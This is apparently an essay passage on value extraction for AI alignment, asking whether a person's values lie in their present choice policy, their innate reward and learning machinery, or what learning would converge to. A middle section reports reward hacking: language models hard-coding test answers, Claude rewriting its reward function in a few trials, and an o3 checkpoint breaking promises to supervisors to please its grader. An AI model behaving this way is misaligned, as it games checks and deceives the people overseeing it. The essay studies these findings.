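# Whether human values lie in the current decision policy or in the learning process that produces it

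## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Value extraction means working out what a person values from a model of their brain or from their behaviour, usually to give an artificial intelligence (AI) a goal that would serve them. It needs a target, which is the feature of the person that the extraction should identify. The target is hard to choose because brains keep changing. At any moment a brain has a way of choosing, along with machinery that revises it through learning, development and reflection. A person's values might lie in the present way of choosing, in the machinery that revises it, or in the way of choosing that the revisions would eventually produce. The choice of target can change the conclusion about what a person values, even when the question is only which of two dishes on a menu they prefer.

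### Why compute values from a brain

If programmers write a list of goals by hand for a powerful AI system that acts on its own, they will probably leave something out. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* responds to this worry by proposing to compute values from how adult human brains make decisions and from those brains' own standards for making them.

A less ambitious plan is to have the machine learn values by observing the people who hold them. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Butlin adopts this plan from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and asks which values the machine should learn, since people value things in many ways. They have dispositions to choose, and attitudes such as desires and beliefs about what is good. They also have evaluations in the brain that may never reach awareness, and inborn tendencies to treat some stimuli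 as good and others as bad. The machine's goal might differ depending on which of these it learned.

AI developers already practise a crude form of value learning called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards answers that would earn high ratings. But a rating is an action, and Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that actions are a narrow projection of the brain activity that produces them. B(t) denotes a person's brain activity over time, and A(t) denotes their observable actions. A brain scan approximates B(t) and might include signals of valuation that never appear in A(t). Donoso therefore proposes training AI models partly on brain recordings. The proposal is theoretical, and Donoso grants that current imaging gives only a simplified picture of the brain.

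Even a perfect scanner's full record of B(t) would contain both the signals that drive today's choices and those that alter tomorrow's, with nothing to mark either kind as the person's values. Zhu (2026) argues in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* that brain data can help decide between two models of how someone chooses, but that no measurement selects the criterion by which the person is better or worse off. That seems right, and it applies equally to value extraction. The choice of target needs an argument that better instruments will not supply. Researchers have given this choice less attention than one might expect. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), work on aligning AI with human values rarely tries to define what values are.

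The choice might matter little if people never changed. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Aronowitz uses the invented example of Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely meant to live by the religious law. She later became an atheist and disavowed rules such as the separation of meat and dairy. Reading her brain in her youth and again now would give different answers about what to put in her kitchen. One could say the later answer is right because it is current. One could also ask what changed her view, whether the same process is still at work, and where it would take her next.

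### One formula and its vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn what to do from trial, error and a numerical reward. It supplies most of the terms in this debate, and a single formula introduces nearly all of them:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

In symbols, with Q for the estimate, α for the learning rate and r for the reward:

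Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

The *value estimate* Q is a learned representation of how good a situation or an action is likely to be. The *reward signal* r is an internal signal that comes with the outcome and raises or lowers the estimate. The bracketed term is the surprise, which is how far the reward is above or below the estimate. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise the brain adds to the estimate. At α = 0 the estimate never changes, and at α = 1 the latest reward replaces it entirely. If the old estimate is 0.6, the reward is 1.2 and the rate is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.9. The whole formula is a *learning rule*.

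A reward signal registers what has just happened, and a value estimate predicts the reward to come. The two are easy to confuse because both are numbers attached to good things. In Aronowitz's example, ordering an ice cream has a high value estimate because it leads to eating the ice cream, but the ordering itself brings little reward.

An *innate reward function* is an inborn rule that ultimately determines how much reward signal a given outcome sets off. According to Butlin, a normal human reward function assigns positive values to food, sex and some social interactions, and negative values to injury and illness. Books, sports and particular friendships do not appear in it, because people have to learn to value them. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might contribute to making AI safe, describes human reward functions as probably dependent on context and bodily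 needs, and liable to change over time. For example, the same bread rewards a hungry person more than a full one.

To act on its estimates, a brain also needs a decision rule, the simplest of which is to take whatever has the highest estimate. Together, the estimates and the rule give a *decision policy*, the mapping from situations to actions that a brain has at a given moment, with its learned settings held fixed. A policy can also depend on how a person divides up the options. Masha has given up the dietary law, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, where someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that this inherited way of dividing up the options is part of what Masha values, because it can lead her to a different lunch. If so, a complete list of her current estimates would miss some of her values, but a description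 of her whole policy would include them.

Most choices bring rewards only after several steps. For these, modellers replace the reward in the bracket with the reward plus a discounted estimate of how good the next situation is. Zhu reviews evidence that brains compute something close to this longer bracket. In classic conditioning experiments, where an animal learns that a cue comes before a reward, an unexpected reward sets off a burst of firing in dopamine neurons. After training, the burst moves to the cue. If the reward then fails to arrive, firing dips below its usual level. The match is good for tasks of this type, but it is far from showing that the same computation explains a change of religion.

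The longer bracket makes it harder to separate choosing from learning, because it includes the estimate of the next situation. The brain has learned that estimate and now uses it to learn further. This is why Butlin includes the word "innate" in the definition of the reward function.

### Three candidate targets

Let θₜ stand for all the learned settings of a brain at time t, value estimates included. The candidates are then as follows.

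**The present policy** is πₜ, where πₜ(s) is the action that the brain would take in situation s with its settings frozen at θₜ.

**The learning process** and its innate reward function form the pair (L, R). The reward function R maps a stimulus x and a bodily state b to a reward signal, r = R(x, b). The learning rule L uses each new experience to update the settings, θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, s, a, r), where a is the action taken in situation s.

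**The limit of the policy** is whatever πₜ₊ₙ settles into as n grows without bound, if it settles at all. The definition must also specify a course of experience and thought, E, because the settings change only in response to experience or thought. The limit is then written π(E), and a different E may give a different limit. *Extrapolation* is the general term for working out what a person would value after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or longer reflection, and anyone who extrapolates is choosing an E.

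Confusing these candidates can do serious damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a system built to learn a person's rewards from their comparisons, when the person is actually judging situations by their long-run value. The system recovers a blend of reward and value, so it comes to treat as ends some things that the person wanted only as means. In the paper's worked example, a policy that maximises the blend scores −1 on the person's true reward, which the paper classes as severe misalignment. Because the example is constructed, it shows that a slight confusion can be ruinous, but not how often it would be.

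### Two dishes

A person eats at the same restaurant every day and chooses between two dishes. Dish A always gives a reward of 0.5, which the person correctly estimates. Dish B is better on average but less reliable. It gives 1.2 on seven plates in eight and −0.4 on the eighth, for an average of 1.0. The person's first estimate of B is 0.6, which is too low but still higher than the estimate of A. The person always orders the dish with the higher estimate and learns at a rate of 0.5.

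So the person orders B. The plate happens to be a bad one, and the reward is −0.4. The update is

0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0.6) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

The estimate of B is now 0.1 and that of A is 0.5. The person orders A the next day, receives 0.5 as expected, and has no surprise to learn from. The same happens the day after. The estimate of B stays at 0.1 permanently, since it can change only when the person eats B.

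What does this person value? It depends on the target, and for the limit it depends on the course of experience too.

| Target | Before the bad plate | After the bad plate |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy | B | A |
| Innate reward function | B | B |
| Limit, if the person goes on choosing as usual | A | A |
| Limit, if the person eats enough of B | B | B |

The first two rows are straightforward. The policy follows the estimates, and the estimates have switched places. The reward function has not changed and still gives B twice the average reward of A.

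In the third row, the limit is A even before the bad plate arrives, though the policy and the reward function both favour B at that point. No plate gives more than 1.2, so the estimate of B can never rise above 1.2. One bad plate brings it down to 0.4 at most (half of 1.2, less 0.2), which is below the estimate of A. If the first plate had been good, the person would only have stayed with B a little longer. A bad plate eventually comes, on average within eight visits, and the person then stops choosing B for good.

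For the last row, someone has to make the person go on eating B. One more plate would probably bring them back to B, since seven times in eight it gives 1.2 and raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.65. But they wouldn't settle there if the learning rate stayed at 0.5, because every bad plate would pull the estimate below 0.5 again and the policy would keep switching between the dishes. If the rate instead shrinks with each plate so that the estimate becomes a plain average, the estimate approaches 1.0 and the policy settles on B. Giving the person "enough samples" therefore involves deciding how they should learn as well as what they should eat.

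Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this trap the hot stove effect. A learner that repeats what has gone well keeps testing the options it overrates and so discovers those mistakes, but it stops testing the options it underrates, so those mistakes survive. This biases the learner against anything risky or new. Slower learning weakens the bias. At a learning rate of 0.05, the bad plate would have lowered the estimate of B only from 0.6 to 0.55, and the person would have ordered B again. But as Denrell and March point out, a slow learner also takes longer to give up on dishes that really are bad.

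People can fall into the trap without giving up B completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers learners who take fewer samples of whatever disappoints them. In one illustration, the option is worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner samples it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative. Each learner's final estimate is simply the average of all their samples, yet these estimates average −0.141 across learners, and nearly 59 per cent are below zero. The bias fades with more samples, but someone who has stopped ordering the dish doesn't get any more. Denrell reports good experimental support for the effect in individuals. Psychologists have also used it, he notes, to explain why people underestimate how far they can trust others, and a person's trust in strangers looks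 much more like a value than their choice of lunch does.

The numbers alone do not settle whether an AI should follow the person's reward function or the policy they learned after the bad plate. In the diner's case, the reward function seems right and the policy seems to be a mistake, because an AI cook that served A for ever would serve the person poorly. But the same numbers also fit a story in which A is an evening without cigarettes, B is an evening with them, and the −0.4 is a night of violent coughing, after which the person never smokes again. An AI that took the innate reward function as its goal would then press cigarettes on somebody who has given them up. Many people who wanted the diner to try B again will want the smoker left alone, and their reason for treating the two cases differently must come from something other than the arithmetic.

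### The positions and what divides them

Some writers hold that a person's values are whatever guides their choices now. On that view the diner now prefers A, and the smoker has quit. Others locate values in what trains the brain, and treat current preferences as estimates that can be wrong. A third group defines values by what a person's preferences would become under good conditions. The best-known view of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Ku's proposal starts from the present brain but allows its values to be revised according to its *higher-order standards*, which are its own criteria for what to value and how to decide.

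The disagreement depends on four questions. Can anyone separate deciding from learning in a real brain, where learned estimates also serve as training signals? What could we learn about each target from choices or brain recordings, given that a diner who gave up on B after one bad plate orders the same way as a diner who never liked it? Which changes of value should an AI follow, and which should it discount as bad luck? Does reflection have a single endpoint, or does the endpoint depend on what happens to come first, as the diner's lunch does?

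## The view that values are what guides choice now

On the simplest of these positions, a person's values are in their present policy. The main argument for this is that the present policy explains what the person does now. Suppose a woman visits an old friend every Sunday. She came to care about the friend because, years ago, the friend's jokes and kindness set off reward signals in her brain. But she goes this Sunday because she cares about the friend now. If a drug had switched off all learning in her brain on Saturday night, she would still go. In symbols, her action is πₜ(s), which depends only on her settings θₜ and her situation s. The learning rule L and the innate reward function R affect what she does only through the settings they have already shaped. Two people with the same settings and different reward functions would act alike today, so on this view they have the same values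 today.

People already reason this way about evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and it gave people a desire for sex and a love of children. Hardly anyone concludes that a couple using contraception really value having as many descendants as possible.

### Reward as a cause of values

In a 2022 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar case about reinforcement learning in general. He imagines an evening out for pizza. The taste triggers a reward signal, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, a step called credit assignment. Those thoughts were mostly about the nearby pizza shop and the fun of seeing friends, so the person becomes more inclined to go out for pizza with friends but doesn't come to want reward itself. Turner allows that if someone had been thinking about their own reward circuits, the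 brain would have strengthened that thought instead, and they might slowly come to care about reward for its own sake.

Under his test, an agent is a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

Some people think that enough training must produce an agent that wants reward, because mathematicians have proved that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume a learner that tries everything. If they applied to people, everyone would travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real learners leave most options untried, and a person who knows what cocaine does can decide never to try it. Others argue that training selects agents for earning reward, so the agents it produces will want reward. But training selects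 just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal in every training maze is also the only red object, the agent might care about the goal, redness, or reward, and selection alone doesn't determine which.

The cocaine example supports the present-policy view in another way. The person who refuses the drug is using their present values to control what their brain will learn next. Almost nobody thinks they already value the drug just because taking it would train them to love it. Turner explains in the same way why people rarely try to stimulate their own reward signals directly, which researchers call wireheading.

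Turner limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which push a learner directly towards actions that earned reward, without planning through a model of the world. He expected the main lessons to extend to learners that do plan, but made an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. Since people plan, the argument applies to them only by analogy. One critic of the essay also doubted that human motives such as the fear of death come from reward learning at all.

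One of Turner's footnotes complicates the human case. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This comes close to failing his test, but it isn't a clear failure because he doesn't equate pleasure with the reward signal. The present-policy view is compatible with the choice either way, because if people choose for the sake of pleasure, pleasure is one of their values. The view requires only that a signal does not become a person's goal merely by having trained them.

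### What later AI systems did

The 2022 essay has dated as a forecast about AI. Turner wrote it to counter the then-common belief that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. By 2025 language models were often cheating at their tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers to a program's tests straight into the code, and people asked him whether this proved him wrong. He replied in *2025 Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that a model that cheats has found an unintended way to look successful, whereas he had been writing about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

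He does withdraw one argument, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But a language model learns about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, from text before its reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

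Newer evidence casts more doubt on that prediction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They tested whether the model followed its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, when what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other, the roles were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

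A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Here too, the model increasingly chose the style that the grader rewarded as training went on, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less.

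This is better evidence of reward-seeking than anyone had in 2022, and part of it comes close to Turner's test. When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished because it believed the grader wanted that. But Turner's prediction is about systems that also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function, and the promise task does not test for that. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might want each of its actions reinforced, or might want to be deployed regardless of its reward.

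The argument that Turner withdrew for language models still seems sound for humans, because people come to love their friends years before they learn that the brain has a reward system. The o3 result does not undermine the present-policy view either. If that checkpoint was following its grader for the grader's own sake, it had come to value the grader's approval. To find that out, the researchers had to change what the model believed and observe what it did, because knowing that reward had trained it was not enough.

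### Dispositions and concepts

Turner and Quintin Pope also proposed an account of human values called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner then worked, defines shards as influences on decision-making that form through reinforcement and activate in particular contexts. When a friend smiles, for example, the resulting reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet up or tell a joke. Over time, this reinforcement forms a friendship shard, which affects what a person does on a free evening but has little effect on how they fill in a tax return. A person's values are then a collection of such influences, some of which may conflict. A man's generosity to his colleagues and meanness to his brother can both reflect his real values.

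*Shard Theory* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with psychological and neuroscientific accounts of learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning in the brain less local than the theory implies. For example, someone persuaded by an argument to give up meat may change what they order in every restaurant at once, without first being rewarded for it in each.

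Beren Millidge, whose work draws on neuroscience and machine learning, starts from those top-down influences. In his account, which he calls speculative, values are mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns from the surrounding culture. As the cortex learns to predict what people will say and do, it places concepts that tend to occur together near one another. Concepts such as fairness become prominent because people constantly use them to judge each other. The brain then attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, partly through praise and blame, and the feelings spread to nearby concepts. Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions come in bundles. Someone who likes one position and keeps hearing it alongside another tends to warm to the second, even if the two aren't logically connected.

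These concepts guide action because innate rewards leave so much open. People who are hungry or cold know what they need, but people who are fed and warm still have to decide what to do with their lives. They often decide by asking what they should do, and the answer that comes to mind is largely shaped by their culture. With practice, this reasoning becomes habitual. If Millidge is right, anyone trying to identify a person's values from their brain should concentrate on these learned concepts and the feelings and habits attached to them, because the older circuits that deliver innate reward would reveal much less. They should also expect contradictions, since nothing in the process forces the concepts to agree.

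Steven Byrnes, a researcher who gives innate reward a larger role, replied that words have no special status. A word can have two meanings, and people easily value one and not the other. Some people have trouble putting their values into words at all. Millidge accepted the point about words themselves. He explained that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which mostly line up with language and are shaped by it. This claim is weaker than the original but more believable, and it is compatible with people valuing things they can't name.

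Byrnes also thinks that wanting to impress one's friends is as basic a drive as hunger, so he leaves less for culture to explain. But he gives a good example of a value outgrowing its causes. Social drives and his circumstances led him to think that acting with integrity was good. He says he now feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he knows nobody would catch him if he didn't. Social approval may explain how he got the value, but he can't be seeking it on those occasions.

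### The questions a person asks

Millidge notes that habits of thought often persist after the values behind them have changed. Masha, who still plans lunch by asking whether to have meat or dairy, seems to be an example. Aronowitz counts this habit as part of what Masha values, arguing against a theory that places all of a person's values in explicit quantities such as reward signals and value estimates.

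Her argument has an empirical part and a philosophical part. Her empirical claim is that the way people divide up possibilities carries information about values that their current reward-based thinking does not contain. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on how people divide ongoing activity into events. In one, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers tend to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German speakers often use one verb for the whole movement. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at the turn. Current rewards would not predict that difference, but knowing someone's native language would help.

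She next claims that these divisions have causes we can understand. Some come from tendencies that all humans share, others from a culture or a person's own past. It also makes practical sense for old divisions to persist, because reorganising the brain's memories every time its values changed would take a lot of work, risk serious errors, and be wasted if the old values returned.

A defender of the explicit theory could accept all this and reply that the divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere. Aronowitz shows what that would require with a formula for the worth of a way of dividing up a problem, c:

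VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for value of representation. U(π_c) is the expected utility of acting on the best plan made with that division, and C(c) measures the effort of thinking with it. A robot built for hedge mazes needs to represent the hedges' height if its job is to trim them, but a floor plan may be enough if its job is to get out. A designer who knows the robot's goal, its surroundings and how much computing each division takes can work out the best one. In that case, the division does reflect only the goal.

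Aronowitz argues that the way humans divide up possibilities is different. Their divisions do not come from their current explicit values and often cannot be predicted from them. Masha's divisions are left over from commitments that her present ones contradict. Aronowitz concludes that how a person divides up possibilities partly constitutes what they value, alongside their explicit rewards.

The empirical claims are plausible, although Aronowitz has found no experiment that tests whether abandoned values survive in the way people divide up their options. The conclusion is less secure, because a division can be independent of current values without containing a value itself. French speakers mark an event when someone turns a corner and German speakers don't, but it is hard to see what difference in values follows. A cook who begins by asking "meat or dairy?" will rarely serve both, so Masha's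 case is stronger because her question affects what she eats.

If Aronowitz is right about cases like this, present values include more than value estimates, as the definition of the present policy already allows. Aronowitz describes Masha as ambivalent, since in one sense she is indifferent to mixing meat and dairy and in another she still cares. On the explicit theory, she ought to change how she plans to fit her atheism. Aronowitz thinks she could also resolve the conflict in the other direction. The policy includes both sides of Masha's ambivalence but doesn't settle which she should give up.

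### Judging a person by their present states

The present-policy view sets aside how Masha came to think as she does. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar omission in the theory of rationality. His view, time-slice rationality, holds that what a person should rationally believe or do at a given moment depends only on their mental states at that moment. Their earlier and later selves have the same standing as other people. What Masha believed at fifteen may be evidence for her now, as a friend's opinion would be, but it has no further authority over her. Hedden supports this partly with puzzles about personal identity. If a machine replaced someone with two exact copies, philosophers could say what each copy should believe without settling which one was the original person.

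People can still have reason to consider their pasts on this view, because the past leaves traces in the present. The diner may remember that their low opinion of dish B is based on a single bad plate. That memory is a present state, and it gives them a reason to distrust the opinion. If they have forgotten the plate, they may have no way of knowing that the opinion is based on so little.

Hedden's thesis is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't imply that values are present states or that an AI should consider only present states. An AI that knew about the forgotten plate could reasonably mention it. But the thesis helps answer the objection that a person at a single moment is too slight to judge. If the requirements of rationality apply to people at moments, it is less strange to attribute values to people at moments too.

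### Moods, mistakes and the wish to improve

The obvious objection is that people's choices vary from hour to hour. A father who is furious at six o'clock might cut his son out of his will, then be horrified at the idea by seven. If values are whatever guides choice now, what he values seems to depend on when we measure it.

This view can account for simple randomness, because a policy can stay the same while the choices it produces vary. Reinforcement-learning models often assume that an agent takes the option with the highest estimated value most of the time and otherwise picks at random. Suppose a diner choosing between two dishes picks at random on one visit in ten. Half of those random picks will be the less preferred dish, so the diner will order it on one visit in twenty. A single order might mislead an observer about the diner's preference, but the policy on every visit is a 95 per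 cent chance of the preferred dish and a 5 per cent chance of the other.

Moods are harder to handle. One can treat the mood as part of the situation s, so that the policy covers what the father would do both when angry and when calm. Scans at six and at seven would then recover the same policy. But an AI managing his will must still know whether to follow the angry part of the policy or the calm part. The defender can point out that even at six o'clock, the father probably believes people should not rewrite their wills in a temper. If he does not believe this, it is hard to find anything in his present state that settles which part to follow.

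Present preferences can also be mistaken, as the diner's preference for A seems to be. The natural reply is that the diner's value is the desire for good food, and the mistake is a false belief that B is bad, which can be corrected. In an example from Aronowitz that fits this reply, Hamza always picks whichever option he thinks will help birds most. When buying windows, he compares single panes with double panes and chooses double because they are slightly safer. He knows that a visible coating matters far more but never thinks to compare coated windows with uncoated ones, so he fails by a standard he already holds.

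This reply has two limits. First, if people's values consist partly in how they divide up their options, then a Hamza who regularly overlooks what matters to birds does not simply have one value and a blind spot. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about birds. Second, the reply works only if the brain stores its aims separately from its beliefs. The diner in the original example had only a number, 0.1, attached to dish B, which could be a false belief about B's taste or simply a dislike. To call the number a mistake, one has to find something else in the diner's head, such as a wish for good food, or appeal to the reward function that trained it, but appealing to the reward function means leaving the present-policy view.

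The last objection is based on people's desire to change. A man with a quick temper may want to be patient. His present policy includes both the temper and the wish, and an AI that served only the temper would ignore part of him. Yet if the AI gives the wish priority, it seems to be following values he doesn't have yet.

A defender of this view can answer that a man's wish to be more patient counts because he has it now. If another man with the same temper and the same capacity for patience had no wish to change, the AI would have no mandate to change him. Wanting to be more patient also doesn't commit a man to everything he would value after ten years of therapy. This is a good answer, and it explains why helping someone quit smoking differs from training them to like what their doctor likes.

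It leaves open how much a person's wish to behave differently should count against their actual behaviour. Byrnes suspects that people's desires about their own desires come disproportionately from a drive for social status. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander of a person who enjoys the thought of studying Swahili but doesn't enjoy studying it, and so keeps intending to study but never does. It isn't obvious that the intention reflects this person's real values.

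A person may also have a much broader wish than a wish for patience, such as to live by whatever they would believe after thinking everything through. If their present values include that wish, respecting their present policy means working out what they would come to believe. But few people who want this have decided which books they would read, whom they would talk to, or how long they would spend reflecting.

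## The view that values lie in what teaches the brain

The diner who gave up dish B after one bad plate seems to have made a mistake. If a person's values lie in what teaches their brain, the mistake was about the diner's innate reward function, which still scores B at twice the average of A. The main attraction of this view is that it treats preferences as something like opinions, which experience can correct.

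In the simplest version of the view, a person's values are their innate reward function. In a more recent version, reward signals are evidence about another quantity that the mind is trying to estimate, so the signals can be wrong too.

### Innate reward as the root of other values

Butlin lists several ways in which people value things, including choices, attitudes, value estimates and dispositions to treat stimuli as valuable. The reward function is one of these dispositions, and Butlin describes it as a person's most fundamental values because people learn their other values from it, and what they learn depends on their circumstances. A girl who grows up beside a frozen lake may come to love skating, but with the same reward function she might have loved surfing if she had grown up beside a warm sea.

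Being fundamental in this sense doesn't make something a good goal for an AI. In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward function defines the best behaviour as whatever earns the most reward, and it also describes the feedback the learner receives. Butlin uses the reward function only to describe the feedback people receive, so he needs a separate argument that an AI should promote what the function rewards. He proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for that person.

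Philosophers disagree about what makes a life good. Some say pleasure, some say getting what one wants, and others give a list of goods that benefit people whether or not they want them. Butlin uses such a list as a rough check. It includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, and what he calls perfectionist goods, such as knowledge, achievement and the development of one's abilities. He adds a check based on the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people a life of simulated experience. Many philosophers think life in the machine would not be good, so we should worry about a target that gives such a life a high score.

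The reward function fits the list fairly well. A high-reward life would have plenty of food and little physical suffering. If high social reward requires real friends and family, it would include them too, and happiness would presumably follow. Butlin thinks perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, but he has some hope for them too. Psychologists argue that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. On that theory, doing a crossword is rewarding for someone who is getting better at crosswords, and a high-reward life would include gaining knowledge and skill.

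The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the assumption that social reward requires real friends. The Experience Machine puts this in doubt, because something that only looks and sounds like friends might be enough. The argument also doesn't guarantee virtue, since a swindler could have good food, loyal friends and crosswords to solve.

### How inborn drives could lead to everything else

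Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how people could go from caring about food and pain to caring about justice. In *Valence & Normativity*, he uses "valence" to mean the brain's running assessment of its current thought, a single number that can be positive or negative. If the thought of getting up has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up, but if the valence is negative, another thought replaces it.

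An innate drive can set the valence directly, as when a hungry person starts to eat. The rest of the time, the brain guesses it from experience. People who open a social media app often find that somebody liked their post, so the thought of opening the app becomes attractive too. Attraction and aversion spread from thought to thought in this way throughout a person's life, but Byrnes claims that they all started with innate drives. He thinks there may be hundreds of these drives, implemented mainly by the hypothalamus and brainstem. His examples in *Two Subsystems* include curiosity and a drive to be kind to one's friends.

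If Byrnes is right, Butlin is right about where values come from. But Byrnes does not conclude that the drives are a person's values. A goal such as getting out of debt consists of learned concepts, whereas a drive is a circuit that emits a signal in certain conditions and need not represent any goal. Byrnes would rather use "values" for whatever people say their values are when asked. He explains what causes values, but someone who wants to make the reward function the target still has to explain why the cause should take precedence over its effects.

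### Stable tastes under changing choices

Economists have their own version of the idea that something constant lies beneath changing preferences. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that nobody need argue about tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take the Latin phrase to mean instead that tastes differ and argument is useless.

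This sounds false, since people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker reply that what people want is not concerts but music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and skill. Let M be appreciation, Z everything else the person enjoys, t the time they spend on music and S their skill as a listener. In any period j,

U = U(M, Z), M_j = M(t_j, S_j), S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …)

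The utility function U never changes, but past appreciation builds skill, so each hour of listening yields more appreciation than it used to. If an hour once gave one unit of appreciation and now gives two, a unit takes thirty minutes instead of sixty. The person consumes more appreciation for the same reason they would buy more of anything that had halved in price.

With heroin, past use has the opposite effect. The person wants euphoria, and each dose means that the same euphoria later takes more heroin to produce. If this only slightly reduces how much euphoria they seek, they use more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Here too, Stigler and Becker see no change in taste.

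An AI that accepted this picture would look for someone's values in their underlying utility function rather than in their record collection, much as Butlin looks for them in the reward function rather than in skating. But Stigler and Becker's paper gives little reason to think that brains contain a utility function. They say that economists should assume stable or changing tastes according to which assumption yields more useful results. Economists can also nearly always model tastes as fixed by adding a hidden variable such as skill, so the method's success is weak evidence about what is fixed in the person. Byrnes doubts that the underlying tastes are the same for everyone, because the relative strengths of innate drives seem to vary substantially between people. For example, some people feel the drive to be liked much more acutely than others do.

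The theory would also give odd results as an account of welfare. Stigler and Becker conclude that someone who takes heroin while accurately foreseeing the consequences has more utility than if somebody stopped them. An AI that served this utility function would help a well-informed addict get heroin.

### Love, science and the electrode

De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, objects that if people ultimately aim at reward signals, then science and love become mere means of triggering responses to food, sex and the like. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to the theory that people only seek pleasure.

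Suppose a widow's closest friend moves abroad, and an AI finds her a new friend who is just as funny and kind. Judged by her innate reward function, she may have lost nothing, but she wants to talk to her old friend. A defender of this view could use Byrnes's distinction and reply that reward taught her to love this friend but is not what she loves, which is close to Turner's argument that reward shapes goals without being the goal. That is probably true, but it undermines the case for using the reward function as the target. If she loves her friend for the friend's own sake, a list of what the function rewards leaves out something she values.

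Wireheading is a more serious problem for this view, because an AI whose goal was to raise the reward signal r = R(x, b) could put an electrode in someone's head and ignore the stimulus x. De Font-Reaulx points out that people treat milder behaviour of this kind, such as compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist it on reflection.

One could instead tell the AI to supply the stimuli that R scores highly. That rules out the electrode, which bypasses the senses, but not the Experience Machine, because a good enough imitation of a friend would reach the brain through the senses just as the friend does.

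Two of Butlin's reasons for pessimism concern this problem. One comes from Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who observed that in the standard theory the agent receives reward as an input, whereas an animal has to work out from what it perceives how rewarding its situation is and generate the signal inside its own brain. Barto concludes that the "agent" of the theory corresponds to something like a little person inside the animal's head. For that inner agent, the rest of the brain is part of the environment, so an electrode could give it a high-reward life.

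Butlin also worries that nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is reward, then any very pleasant life is a high-reward life, even one spent in the machine. If pleasure is only a signal of reward, or one kind of reward among several, a very pleasant life may not be a high-reward life.

Some people might refuse a fake feeling of success but accept real admiration for something they hadn't done. A reader of Byrnes's essay *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* asked why a mathematician would refuse a drug that felt like solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Byrnes replied that the drug would sound like cocaine to the mathematician, but he suspected that at least some people would agree to learn the solution in secret and take full credit for it. Neither the electrode's target nor a simple preference for reality predicts both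 choices.

### Several reward functions, or none

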